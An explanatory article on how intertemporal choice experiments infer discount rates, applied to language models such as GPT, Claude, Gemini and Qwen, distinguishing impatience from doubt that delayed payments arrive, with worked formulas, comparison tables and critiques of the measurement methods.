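# Time Preference or Distrust? What Intertemporal Choices Reveal About Language Models

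## How a discount rate is inferred from choices

Economists and psychologists study intertemporal choices, which are decisions whose costs and benefits arrive at different times, such as saving for a pension or leaving school to take a job. The usual experiment offers people a choice between less money early (the smaller-sooner option) and more money after a delay (the larger-later option). The experimenter uses a series of these choices to infer a discount rate, which measures how fast a reward loses value the longer it is delayed. Researchers now put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly because businesses may soon let these models make economic decisions.

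In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model from November 2025, to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and $105 in a month. It took the $100 in one of 20 trials. A return of 5 per cent a month compounds to almost 80 per cent over a year, so taking the $100 needs some explaining.

The model may have been impatient, valuing $105 in a month less than $100 now simply because it came later. Or it may have doubted that the $105 would be paid. Even a slight doubt would be enough, because a chooser with no impatience who cares only about expected dollars does better with the $100 once the chance of being paid the $105 drops below about 95 per cent. Gemini gave both kinds of reason in its written explanation, noting that cash in hand is useful at once and that the payer might default or the user might forget to claim the money.

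A guaranteed payment can show whether a model is impatient or doubtful. If a bank guarantees the $105 and sends it automatically, a doubtful model will wait for it, but an impatient model will still take the $100 because the larger payment is a month away. The difference matters to anyone who lets a model manage their savings, since an impatient model will pass up good investments however safe they are, while a doubtful one only needs better evidence that the money will arrive.

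Economists faced this ambiguity long before language models existed. John Rae, the Scottish economist who opened the subject in 1834, listed the uncertainty of life among the reasons people fail to save, and cited sailors and soldiers as examples of spendthrifts. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) therefore distinguishes time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later outcome, including uncertainty, from time preference, which is only the preference for having something good sooner. Pure time preference, in the strict sense, is valuing an outcome less only because it comes later, with its probability, size and costs held fixed. The experiments try to measure pure time preference by recording choices.

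### From a list of offers to an annual rate

The procedure starts with a list of paired offers. In the version Fish and colleagues ran on 16 models, each pair offered $100 now or a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger amount rose from $100.10 to $105 in ten-cent steps for the one-month delay, and from $111 to $250 in one-dollar steps for the five-year delay. There were 240 offers across the four delays. The researchers put each one to the model as a separate question, asking it to choose for the user and explain the choice.

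A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions because it draws each piece of its text at random from likely continuations. So Fish and colleagues asked every question 20 times. They swapped the order of the two options in half of the repetitions, in case a model tended to choose whichever it read first. The raw result for each X is the fraction of the 20 answers that chose the larger-later option.

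As X increases, the share of choices for the later sum should rise from zero to one. The indifference amount is the value of X at which this share passes one half, where the chooser takes either option equally often. A perfectly consistent chooser's share would jump from zero to one at that point, but a real model's usually rises gradually. Fish and colleagues therefore fit a step to the curve, choosing the position that leaves the smallest area between the two. For a single delay and a steadily rising curve, this position is the indifference amount, because moving the step to the right shrinks the area while the share there is below one half and enlarges it afterwards. The remaining area also measures how inconsistent the answers were. Fish and colleagues divide it by the range of sums offered and subtract the result from one to get a reliability score. A model that chose by coin toss would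 score 0.5.

What remains is to turn dollars into a rate. The implied annual rate is the continuously compounded interest rate that would make the indifference amount equal in value to the immediate sum:

implied annual rate = ln(X / 100) / T

Here X is the indifference amount, ln is the natural logarithm and T is the delay in years. Continuous compounding means interest is added without pause, so a rate of 10 per cent turns $100 into $110.52 over a year, instead of the $110 that annual compounding would give.

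An invented model is offered $100 now or a larger amount in one month. It chooses to wait in 3 answers out of 20 when the later amount is $101.50, in 10 when it is $102, and in 18 when it is $102.50, so its indifference amount is $102. The logarithm of 1.02 is 0.0198, and dividing by one twelfth of a year gives 0.238, or 23.8 per cent a year. If the same model is indifferent at $106 when the delay is one year, the implied annual rate is 5.8 per cent, because the logarithm of 1.06 is 0.058. The annual rate implied by the one-month delay is about four times the rate implied by the one-year delay, even though the extra amount is $2 rather than $6.

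At a delay of one month, the formula multiplies by twelve, so each dollar added to the indifference amount, whether from impatience, worry or a rounding habit, raises the rate by nearly twelve percentage points, compared with about one point at a delay of one year. The list also limits the rates that can be measured. A chooser who refuses $105 in a month every time has an implied rate of at least 58.5 per cent, but a list that ends at $105 cannot show how much higher the rate is.

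Experimenters use much the same method with human subjects. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2020) calls the whole family of designs "money earlier or later". Some experimenters show the entire list at once and look for the row where the subject switches from the early payment to the late one. Others present each pair separately in random order, which is closer to what Fish and colleagues did. Still others ask the subject to fill in the sum that would make the two options equal. Cohen and colleagues report the logarithm of the ratio without dividing by the delay. In their example, a person indifferent between $20 today and $30 in seven days requires a return of 40.5 per cent for the week. That is over 2,000 per cent as an annual rate, which should not be read as a steady rate for the coming year.

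This method works only if the share of later choices rises with X. *Sparks of Rationality*, a 2026 comparison of language models with human judgement, used a related design that maps this share against both the delay and the percentage premium for waiting. For most of the models, the fitted surface does not slope consistently as expected. When a curve rises and falls irregularly, there may be several crossing points or none, and a rate fitted to it means little. Poor arithmetic could also distort the inferred rate, so Fish and colleagues repeated their test with an interest rate stated in the question. The models they checked then chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time, so arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain the rates these models show when the question doesn't state one.

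### Three shapes of discounting

An indifference amount shows how much a delayed dollar is worth now. If $125 in a year is worth $100 now, then a dollar due in a year is worth 80 cents now, assuming that value is proportional to money. Repeating this calculation for many delays gives the composite discount function D(T), which describes how value falls with delay in the observed choices, whatever the cause. With no delay, D is 1, and the implied annual rate at any delay T is −ln D(T) / T. Three shapes of D are common.

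Exponential discounting is compound interest run backwards:

D(T) = e^(−rT)

Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value in every month of delay, so the implied annual rate is r at every delay. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) describe the resulting behaviour as waiting while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and collecting once it no longer does. An exponential discounter who prefers $105 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve will still prefer to wait for the $105 when the twelve months are up. Cohen and colleagues explain that only exponential discounting guarantees this consistency if the chooser's discounting depends only on how far off a reward is.

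Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists tend to favour, has the form

D(T) = 1 / (1 + kT)

with k setting the steepness. Value falls quickly at first and ever more slowly later on, since the discount rate at delay T is k / (1 + kT) and shrinks as T grows. A taste for the near future could produce this curve, though so could uncertainty about how risky the wait is.

Beta-delta discounting, also called quasi-hyperbolic, gives an immediate reward its full value and cuts everything else once:

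D(0) = 1, and D(T) = β × δ^T for any delay above zero

Beta (β) is a factor below one that applies to every delayed reward, however long the delay. Delta (δ) is an ordinary exponential discount factor, applied once for each year of delay.

The table compares the three, with parameters set so that a dollar due in a year is worth 80 cents today under all of them. Each cell gives the present value of a delayed dollar, followed by the implied annual rate.

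| | One month | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, r = 0.223 | 0.982 (22.3%) | 0.800 (22.3%) | 0.328 (22.3%) |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 0.980 (24.7%) | 0.800 (22.3%) | 0.444 (16.2%) |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.9, δ = 0.889 | 0.891 (138.2%) | 0.800 (22.3%) | 0.499 (13.9%) |

An experimenter who asked only about one year could not tell these choosers apart. At one month, the beta-delta chooser's inferred annual rate is far higher than the others', because the whole ten per cent cut falls within a single month and the formula multiplies it by twelve. The exponential and hyperbolic choosers' one-month answers differ by a fraction of a cent, and only the five-year question separates them clearly.

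In the earlier choice between $100 now and $105 in a month, the exponential chooser values the later payment at $103.07 and the hyperbolic chooser values it at $102.86, so both wait. The beta-delta chooser values it at $93.58 and takes the $100. A front-end delay is a wait added to both options, so that the choice becomes, for example, $100 in twelve months or $105 in thirteen. Beta then reduces both sums by the same proportion and doesn't affect the comparison. The options now differ by only one month of delta, which makes the $105 worth about four per cent more than the $100, so the beta-delta chooser waits.

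This pattern, a higher implied rate for delays that start now than for equal delays that start later, is called diminishing impatience. The hyperbolic chooser shows it too, in a milder form. Theorists call it present bias when they attribute it to a preference for the present itself, which they usually represent with beta. The algebra doesn't require that interpretation. A beta of 0.9 can describe someone who discounts all delayed money by an extra ten per cent because they prefer immediate money, but it fits equally well someone who thinks one delayed payment in ten never comes.

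### What the inference takes for granted

Inferring values from choices in this way is called revealed preference. The researcher observes which option the chooser picks and concludes that the chooser valued it more. This avoids having to trust what choosers say about themselves, but it assumes that they value the options as written. The calculation treats "$105 in a month" as a certain $105 that arrives on the day, with no trouble to anyone.

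*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), which studies the inner workings of a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a choice rule that makes this assumption. Under the rule, an option's value is its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay, and the model picks the option with the higher value. The rule has no term for the chance of payment. If a model discounts a promise because promises sometimes fail, the weight on delay will include that discount, which will then look like a temporal preference.

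Human experiments have the same gap. In Walter Mischel's marshmallow test, children aged three to five could have a lesser treat right away or a better one if they waited for the experimenter to come back. Nobody told them how long the wait would be. Cohen and colleagues point out that a child's decision therefore depended partly on beliefs about when the experimenter would return and what the experimenter would do, and that the study did not measure those beliefs. For choices about money, they write that the return a subject requires is an observed indifference point and "not necessarily a preference parameter".

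The standard model in economics made this easy to forget. In 1937 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed that people add up the satisfaction they expect in each future period, discounting each period at one constant rate. That single rate combined the different influences Rae had illustrated with sailors, generous parents and impulsive consumers. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. According to Frederick and colleagues, the formula was so simple, and so similar to compound interest, that economists adopted it almost at once despite Samuelson's reservations.

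With language models, it is also unclear whose preference the choices reveal. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a chat in which a model had completed a list of choices between amounts from 13 to 20 cents and 20 cents in four weeks. When asked how it had arrived at its answers, the model replied that it recognised a classic test of discount rates, has no preferences of its own, and had estimated a rate typical of people. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence of how it reached its answers. But if this account is even roughly right, the indifference amount measured the model's guess about people, and applying the formula carefully would not have revealed this.

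A rule that is to hold all of these possibilities needs more terms than a weight on delay. Write S for the smaller sum available now and X for the larger sum due after a delay T. The chooser takes the larger-later option when

d(T) × p(T) × v(X) − c > v(S)

The first factor, d(T), is pure time preference, and equals one for a chooser who does not mind waiting in itself. The term p(T) is the probability, as the chooser sees it, that the payment arrives. The value of the delayed sum, v(X), need not rise in proportion to the number of dollars. The term c is the effort, attention or money it takes to wait for the payment, remember it and collect it, measured in the same units as the other values. The term v(S) is the value of having the smaller sum now, including whatever the chooser could do with it in the meantime.

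## What tests on language models have found

The first researchers to put these questions to language models found them less patient than people. Goli and Singh tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. They reported that GPT-3.5 took the earlier reward almost regardless of the later one's value, and that GPT-4 weighed the two but still discounted more steeply than human subjects. *LLM economicus?* (2024), by Ross, Kim and Lo, also found models less patient than people. Those models are long out of date, and studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe newer ones as patient. But the studies' estimates of how patient differ by a factor of ten or more, and some of the widest gaps are between two tests of the same model.

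### Hyperbolic curves and the weight of the future

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to work out what language models value by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. To study time, they offered a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. Their standard question described two possible states of the world and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

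For each delay, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between zero and one, to the share of answers in which the model chose the later sum. They took the point where the curve crossed one half as the indifference amount. The indifference amounts for all the delays gave a discount curve for each model, and the researchers then checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic function fit this curve better.

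For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the hyperbola fitted the curve closely and the exponential fitted it poorly. Across models, all from 2024 or earlier, higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went with a better hyperbolic fit and a worse exponential one. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve from this main analysis, so the trend does not cover those models.

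They also concluded that the larger models "place considerable weight on future value", because people also discount hyperbolically and a hyperbola falls ever more slowly at long delays. The shape of the curve can't establish this. In the formula 1 / (1 + kT), the delay T appears only multiplied by k, so a higher k squeezes the curve along the time axis without changing its form. A hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.05 per year values $1,000 due in five years at $800, while one with a k of 5 per year values it at $38. An exponential chooser with a rate of 5 per cent a year values it at $779, about twenty times as much as the steep hyperbolic chooser does. With these numbers, the steep hyperbolic chooser values the money more than the exponential one only at delays beyond about 130 years, and the longest delay in the experiment was five years.

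A narrower version of the claim is true. If a hyperbola and an exponential give the same value at one delay, the hyperbola gives more weight to everything later, as the five-year column of the earlier table shows. But how much weight a particular language model gives the future depends on k, which comparing fitting errors does not determine.

A hyperbolic discount curve can also result from calculating simple interest. A hyperbolic chooser is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,000 × (1 + kT) after T months, so the extra amount required grows by the same sum each month. An exponential chooser requires compound interest. A model that added $20 for each month of waiting, without compounding, would fit a hyperbola perfectly even if it had no special preference for the near future. The better hyperbolic fit in larger models could come from either such a preference or simple-interest arithmetic.

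The range of offers makes low discount rates hard to measure. A chooser with a rate of 5 per cent would be indifferent at $1,004 after one month and at $1,284 after five years. Both sums are near the bottom of a scale that runs to $30,000. A small error in placing the S-shaped curve could therefore make a patient chooser look impatient, especially at short delays.

### Rates from 4 to 11 per cent

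Fish and colleagues used a much narrower range of offers and measured the level of discounting directly. They tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. To get one figure per model, they pooled the four delays, tried every annual rate from 0 to 20 per cent in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and kept the one that best matched the model's answers on average.

The table gives the results. Reliability is the score described earlier, on which random choices would get 0.5. Competency is the share of correct choices when the question states which interest rate to apply.

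| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability | Competency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 0.97 |
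| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | not tested |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Fourteen of the 16 rates fall between 3.8 and 7.5 per cent. The two higher rates belong to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which different companies released about a year apart, so a model's age alone does not explain them.

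A model can get a low reliability score because it answers the same question differently on different occasions, or because its answers are consistent at each delay but imply a different rate at each one, so that no single rate fits them all. The second cause partly explains Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score. It scores at least 0.89 at each delay separately but only 0.84 when one rate is fitted to all of them, because its rate is much higher at one month than at longer delays.

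A high reliability score shows only that a model's answers are consistent. A model that ignored the dates and always picked the larger number would choose the later sum in every offer. Its answers would match any rate below about 1 per cent perfectly, so the method would give it perfect reliability and a rate of roughly half a per cent. No model in the table has a rate near that, so all of them turned down some of the larger sums.

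Newer models tend to be more reliable, with release date accounting for about half of the variation between models. None of the studies described here tested a model released in the second half of 2026, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued or what the newest models' rates are.

### Arithmetic and wording

In the competency test, Fish and colleagues checked the models' arithmetic by telling them to follow a continuously compounded annual rate, from 1 to 20 per cent, and offering them only the two closest sums on either side of the correct switching point. At 10 per cent over one year the switching point is $110.52, so a model had to refuse $109 and $110 and accept $111 and $112. Fifteen models took the test (Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Pro by then), and six of them scored a rounded 1.00. These near-perfect scores don't show that a model does the same calculation when nobody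 gives it a rate. It could just as well follow a rule of thumb, such as refusing to wait a month for less than a dollar.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether incidental wording affected the rate, by giving six of the models a user's name chosen from a set of 36. The choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, and the names explained about 0.3 per cent, which was indistinguishable from chance. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did treat users with typically female names as slightly less patient, with a mean rate of 13.0 per cent against 12.3 per cent for typically male names. These results are good evidence that a trivial change in wording has little effect on the rate. But changing the name doesn't change the offer, so the test can't show whether the rate would change if the question described the payment, the currency or the purpose of the choice differently.

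Instructions about outlook change the choices models make. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki and colleagues gave models prompts that favoured either the present or the future and measured how much the choices differed, which they call the manipulability of time orientation. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, chose the later options when the prompt was oriented towards the future. They adjusted only partly to descriptions of who the user was or where the user lived. A developer may welcome a model that follows such instructions, but the finding complicates the idea that a model has one discount rate, since a rate measured with a neutral prompt describes the model's default behaviour.

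The size of the sums may also influence a model's advice. A model might react to particular numbers, for instance by treating $1,000 as a round target, instead of comparing the two payments as a ratio. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) describes a design that can detect this. In each question, a user has been offered one sum now or another after a delay and wants a recommendation in a few words. The 768 questions cover every combination of eight ratios between the two sums, 12 delays and eight overall scales. For a given ratio and delay, a model whose advice depends only on the rate of return should give the same advice at all eight scales. A person might not, since waiting for an extra $5 can feel different from waiting for an extra $500 even when the percentage is the same.

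### Two measurements of the same models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists have used since the 1990s. It consists of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum after a number of days, such as $31 today or $85 in seven days. The answers yield an estimate of k, the steepness of a hyperbolic discount function. For two small Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, k was 0.0025 and 0.0016 respectively. It was also 0.0016 for both of the commercial systems tested, which the researchers list only as Gemini and Claude, compared with about 0.013 for people.

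Rios-Sialer and colleagues summarise this as discount rates three to eight times lower than the human level. The threefold figure comes from a condition in which the 4-billion-parameter model answered as a heroin-dependent patient, which raised its k to 0.0041. Such patients discount steeply in human studies. Without the role, all four models had rates five to eight times lower than the human figure.

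The questionnaire has only 27 fixed offers, so it can do little more than sort choosers into bands, which is probably why three of the four systems have exactly the same k. The test is also famous, so the models' training text may well include it, along with explanations of how to score it.

The researchers then reused the 27 questions, keeping each immediate sum and delay but varying the later sum to find where the model switched from taking the money today to waiting. They searched up to 20 times the immediate sum, repeatedly halving the remaining range. The median k was 0.018 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.057 for the 8-billion one, both now above the human figure. The smaller model's k was seven times its questionnaire estimate, and the larger model's was about 36 times.

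Those medians cover 26 of the 27 questions for the 4-billion model but only eight for the 8-billion model, because they exclude questions without a switching point. This leaves out some of the most extreme answers. When the researchers asked the 4-billion model to reason in writing first, for example, it took $31 today even when the alternative was a guaranteed $620 in a week. That answer corresponds to a k of more than 2.7, but the median excludes it.

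Estimates of k also varied widely within a single model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the mean was 0.076, four times the median, and the largest value was 0.657. If a hyperbolic function with one fixed k described the model, the search would have returned roughly the same k for every question. The search method may add to the scatter. Halving the range works when a chooser switches once, from "now" to "later", as the later sum grows. If the answers switch back and forth, the search still finds one of the switches, but which one depends on the sums it tried.

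The two Qwen models looked patient when tested with the questionnaire's fixed offers and impatient when tested with a search over many offers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable preference function of the kind that describes human discounting. The evidence supports this conclusion for the Qwen models. They didn't run the search on Gemini or Claude, so those larger systems might have given similar answers under both methods.

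### The estimates in one unit

The k values reported by Rios-Sialer and colleagues are per day, which matters when comparing them with the rates from Fish and colleagues. One of the reported switching points shows this. In the patient role, and reasoning in writing, the 4-billion-parameter model switched from $47 today to a later sum when that sum reached $925 in 160 days. At indifference, k equals the proportional increase divided by the delay. With the delay in days, that is (925 / 47 − 1) / 160, or 0.117, which matches the median they report for that condition. Reading 0.0016 as a yearly figure would make the models look 365 times as patient as they were.

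With k per day and T in years, a hyperbolic chooser has an

implied annual rate = ln(1 + 365kT) / T

The table applies this formula at one month and one year. The rates from Fish and colleagues are the same in both columns because their pooled method assigns a single rate to all delays. The questionnaire's longest delay is about six months, so the one-year figures for k are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

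| Chooser and method | Reported estimate | Annual rate at one month | Annual rate at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, lowest in Fish and colleagues | 3.8% per year | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, highest in Fish and colleagues | 11.4% per year | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | k = 0.0016 per day | 57% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | k = 0.0025 per day | 88% | 65% |
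| People, questionnaire | k = 0.013 per day | 400% | 175% |
| Qwen3-4B, search for switching points | k = 0.018 per day | 524% | 202% |
| Qwen3-8B, search for switching points | k = 0.057 per day | 1,207% | 308% |

The questionnaire results that Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe as suggesting extreme patience correspond to discount rates of 46 per cent a year or more. Those rates are patient only in comparison with the human subjects, whose answers imply 175 per cent. A model that advised a client to turn down a safe return of 40 per cent a year would be a bad adviser, even if it appeared more patient than people on a questionnaire. Some of the contrast between "patient" and "impatient" models in this literature therefore comes from the choice of comparison.

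Fish and colleagues found rates of 4.9 to 11.3 per cent for Google's Gemini models and 5.3 to 11.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude models. On the questionnaire, a Gemini model and a Claude model each came out at 46 per cent, four to nine times as high. The yardstick does not explain this gap between the first four rows. Both tests used small sums, and their delays overlap between one and six months. The versions of the models may have differed, and the questionnaire's bands are coarse. The questions also differed in whose money was at stake and whether the model had to explain its answer. Because these differences occur together, the studies can't show which one matters.

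The curves in Mazeika and colleagues don't help establish how high the discount rate is, because their analysis concerns which curve shape fits best. For now, any claim that a language model discounts the future at a specific annual rate should include the model's name and the wording of the question.

### Answers that are not preferences

A fitted discount rate describes a preference only if the model was responding to the amounts and dates. Random variation between answers is the least serious problem, because enough repetitions will still locate the point where the model is equally likely to choose either option. Other habits shift that point or make it meaningless.

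One such habit is choosing by position. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome "A" stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". Asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers turns this into an even split. They argue that the even split is the right reading, because a model that has no preference but must pick a letter may have a default. As evidence, they show that averaging the two orders makes a model's preferences on new pairs easier to predict.

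This is a reasonable defence of averaging, but averaging can still mislead when the aim is to estimate discount rates, because the indifference amount is by definition the sum at which the choices split evenly. If a model falls back on "A" whenever the comparison is hard, its averaged choices will split evenly over a whole range of sums. The averaged data look the same whether the model values the two payments equally throughout that range or has not compared them at all. Fish and colleagues' reliability score gives some protection, since it falls towards 0.5 as this range widens.

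Other models respond to the delay in the wrong direction. The tests in *Sparks of Rationality* covered open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. A typical question offered $11 today or $25 in seven days, and told the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the time. The later sums went up to $85 and the delays up to 180 days. The researchers summarised each model's choices with the formula

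P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where d is the delay, r is the premium for waiting as a fraction of the smaller sum, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between zero and one. The model is indifferent where the expression in brackets is zero, that is, where r = −(b₀ + b₁d) / b₂. For any chooser who dislikes delay and likes money, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the premium needed for indifference goes up with the delay.

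The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model required less compensation for a longer wait. Neither a discount function that falls with delay nor a fear that later payments will fail can produce this result. Randomness is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers always took the model's most probable next word. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came closest to the expected pattern. It required larger premiums for longer delays, although the size of those premiums changed when the researchers switched its written reasoning on or off.

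Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested more directly whether models take dates into account. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. In many of the questions, they added a time horizon by which the money had to serve its purpose. If the horizon is between one and five years, only the six-month payment can arrive in time, so a model can find the right answer by comparing dates, without an interest rate or a view about patience. They put 960 versions of the question to each of 30 models, varying the order, the labels, the sums and the surrounding story.

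The strongest commercial models, which were the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, gave the right answer 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models, though, seemed to rely on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. The other models did worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and the main subject of the study, picked the payment that could not arrive in time in 47 to 53 per cent of cases. Although this rate is close to chance, the researchers found that the order of the options was driving the model's answers, while the size of the reward had almost no effect.

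The same model answered consistently when the question mentioned no deadline, even when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Consistent choices between money now and money later are therefore weak evidence that a model has understood when the money arrives. A model that makes them might also choose to wait ten years for a payment needed in two, and a discount-rate formula would count that choice as patience.

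## The chance that a delayed payment never arrives

A model that reads the dates correctly may still prefer the earlier money because it doubts that the later payment will come. In the choice rule d(T) × p(T) × v(X) − c > v(S), this doubt lowers p(T), the chance of payment. If a chooser does not mind waiting, values money in proportion to its amount and has no trouble collecting it, then d(T) is one, c is zero, and doubt is its only reason to discount the later payment. It takes the later sum whenever p(T) × X is larger than S, so its composite discount function D(T) equals p(T).

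### A known risk

*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat the fruit before it ripens. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the crows come, given that they have not come yet. For a promise of money, the equivalent event could be the payer's bankruptcy, a lost record, or anything else that permanently prevents payment.

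Suppose the hazard rate is a constant λ. The promise survives a short interval Δ with probability 1 − λΔ. To survive the whole delay it must get through T/Δ such intervals in a row, which has probability (1 − λΔ)^(T/Δ). As the intervals shrink, this becomes

p(T) = e^(−λT)

This is the exponential discount function from earlier, with the hazard rate λ in place of the discount rate r. Someone who thinks promises fail at a rate of 10 per cent a year makes the same choices as someone who trusts every promise and has a pure time preference of 10 per cent a year. A chooser who has a pure time preference ρ and also expects a hazard rate λ discounts at ρ + λ, and choices between dated sums reveal only that total.

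### An unknown risk

People rarely know the hazard rate. Peter Sozou, an evolutionary theorist, worked out in 1998 what happens when the rate is constant but the chooser is unsure what it is. The chooser should work out the chance of payment under each possible rate, then average these chances, giving more weight to the more likely rates. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, write the average as an integral:

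D(T) = ∫ f(λ) e^(−λT) dλ, taken over all λ from zero to infinity

Here f(λ) is a probability density, which describes how likely the chooser thinks each hazard rate is. Sozou used an exponential density with mean k, f(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k), under which rates near zero are the most likely and higher rates become steadily less so. Putting this into the integral and combining the exponents gives

D(T) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + T)) dλ = (1/k) × 1 / (1/k + T) = 1 / (1 + kT)

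This is the same hyperbola that psychologists fit to choices. Here k is the average hazard rate expected by a chooser with no time preference, whereas psychologists usually interpret k as a measure of how impatient a person is.

Averaging exponential curves with different rates gives a curve that is not exponential, because the average hazard rate falls over time. Suppose 50 promises come from reliable payers with a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, and 50 from unreliable payers with a rate of 18 per cent. The average rate starts at 10 per cent. After ten years, about 41 of the reliable payers' promises survive, but only 8 of the unreliable payers' do. Because most of the riskier promises have failed, the survivors' average hazard rate is 4.7 per cent, even though no payer has become more reliable.

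A single promise from an unknown payer works the same way. Each year without a failure is evidence that its hazard rate is low. After T such years, Bayes's rule turns Sozou's exponential density, which has mean k, into another exponential density with mean k / (1 + kT). The table compares the results for k = 0.1 per year with those for a chooser who knows that the hazard rate is 10 per cent.

| Delay | Chance of payment, known rate | Chance of payment, unknown rate | Implied annual rate, unknown | Expected hazard rate if the promise has survived so far |
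|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90.5% | 90.9% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 5 years | 60.7% | 66.7% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| 10 years | 36.8% | 50.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| 30 years | 5.0% | 25.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |

When the delay is one year, the two choosers make nearly the same choices. When it is ten years, the chooser who knows the rate needs $272 to give up $100 now, while the one who is uncertain about it needs $200.

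The exact hyperbola depends on how unsure the chooser is. Tannira and Bettencourt give the result for a wider family of beliefs, the gamma distributions, which have a mean k and a shape n:

D(T) = (1 + kT/n)^(−n)

When n is one, this is Sozou's hyperbola. A larger n describes a chooser who is surer of the hazard rate, and as n grows the curve approaches the exponential. If n is four, the standard deviation of the chooser's belief is half the mean, rather than equal to it as when n is one, and the chance of payment after 30 years is 10.7 per cent. Any uncertainty about a constant hazard rate makes the implied rate fall with delay, but only one amount of uncertainty gives the psychologists' formula.

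Omar Azfar added an ordinary exponential time preference to this account in 1999. The discount function becomes e^(−ρT) / (1 + kT), which raises the implied annual rate by ρ at every delay. With ρ at 3 per cent and k at 0.1, the rate falls from 12.5 per cent at one year to 7.6 per cent at 30 years. It approaches ρ only at delays far longer than any experiment with money has used.

### Asking again ten years later

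Dasgupta and Maskin point out that "hyperbolic discounting" refers to two different things. One is diminishing impatience, which an experimenter can measure in a single day by asking about both near and distant pairs of dates. The other is a change of mind, in which someone plans to wait for the larger reward but later takes the smaller one when it is available soon. Writers often treat evidence of diminishing impatience as proof that people change their minds. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, knew of no experiment on diminishing impatience that had asked its subjects again at a later date.

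The uncertain chooser shows diminishing impatience entirely because it doubts that delayed payments will arrive. With k = 0.1, it values $107 in a year at $107 / 1.1, or $97.27, so it would rather take $100 now. If both dates move ten years into the future, the $100 is worth $50.00 and the $107, due in year eleven, is worth $50.95, so the chooser prefers to wait for the larger payment.

Suppose ten years pass and the promise still holds. The experimenter asks the same chooser whether it would like the $100 now or the $107 in a year. A chooser who applied the original formula afresh would value the $107 at $97.27 and take the $100, abandoning the plan to wait. But a chooser who follows Bayes's rule would have lowered its expected hazard rate to 5 per cent after ten years without a failure. The chance that the promise survives one more year is then 20/21, or 95.2 per cent, so the $107 is worth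 $101.90 and the chooser waits, as planned.

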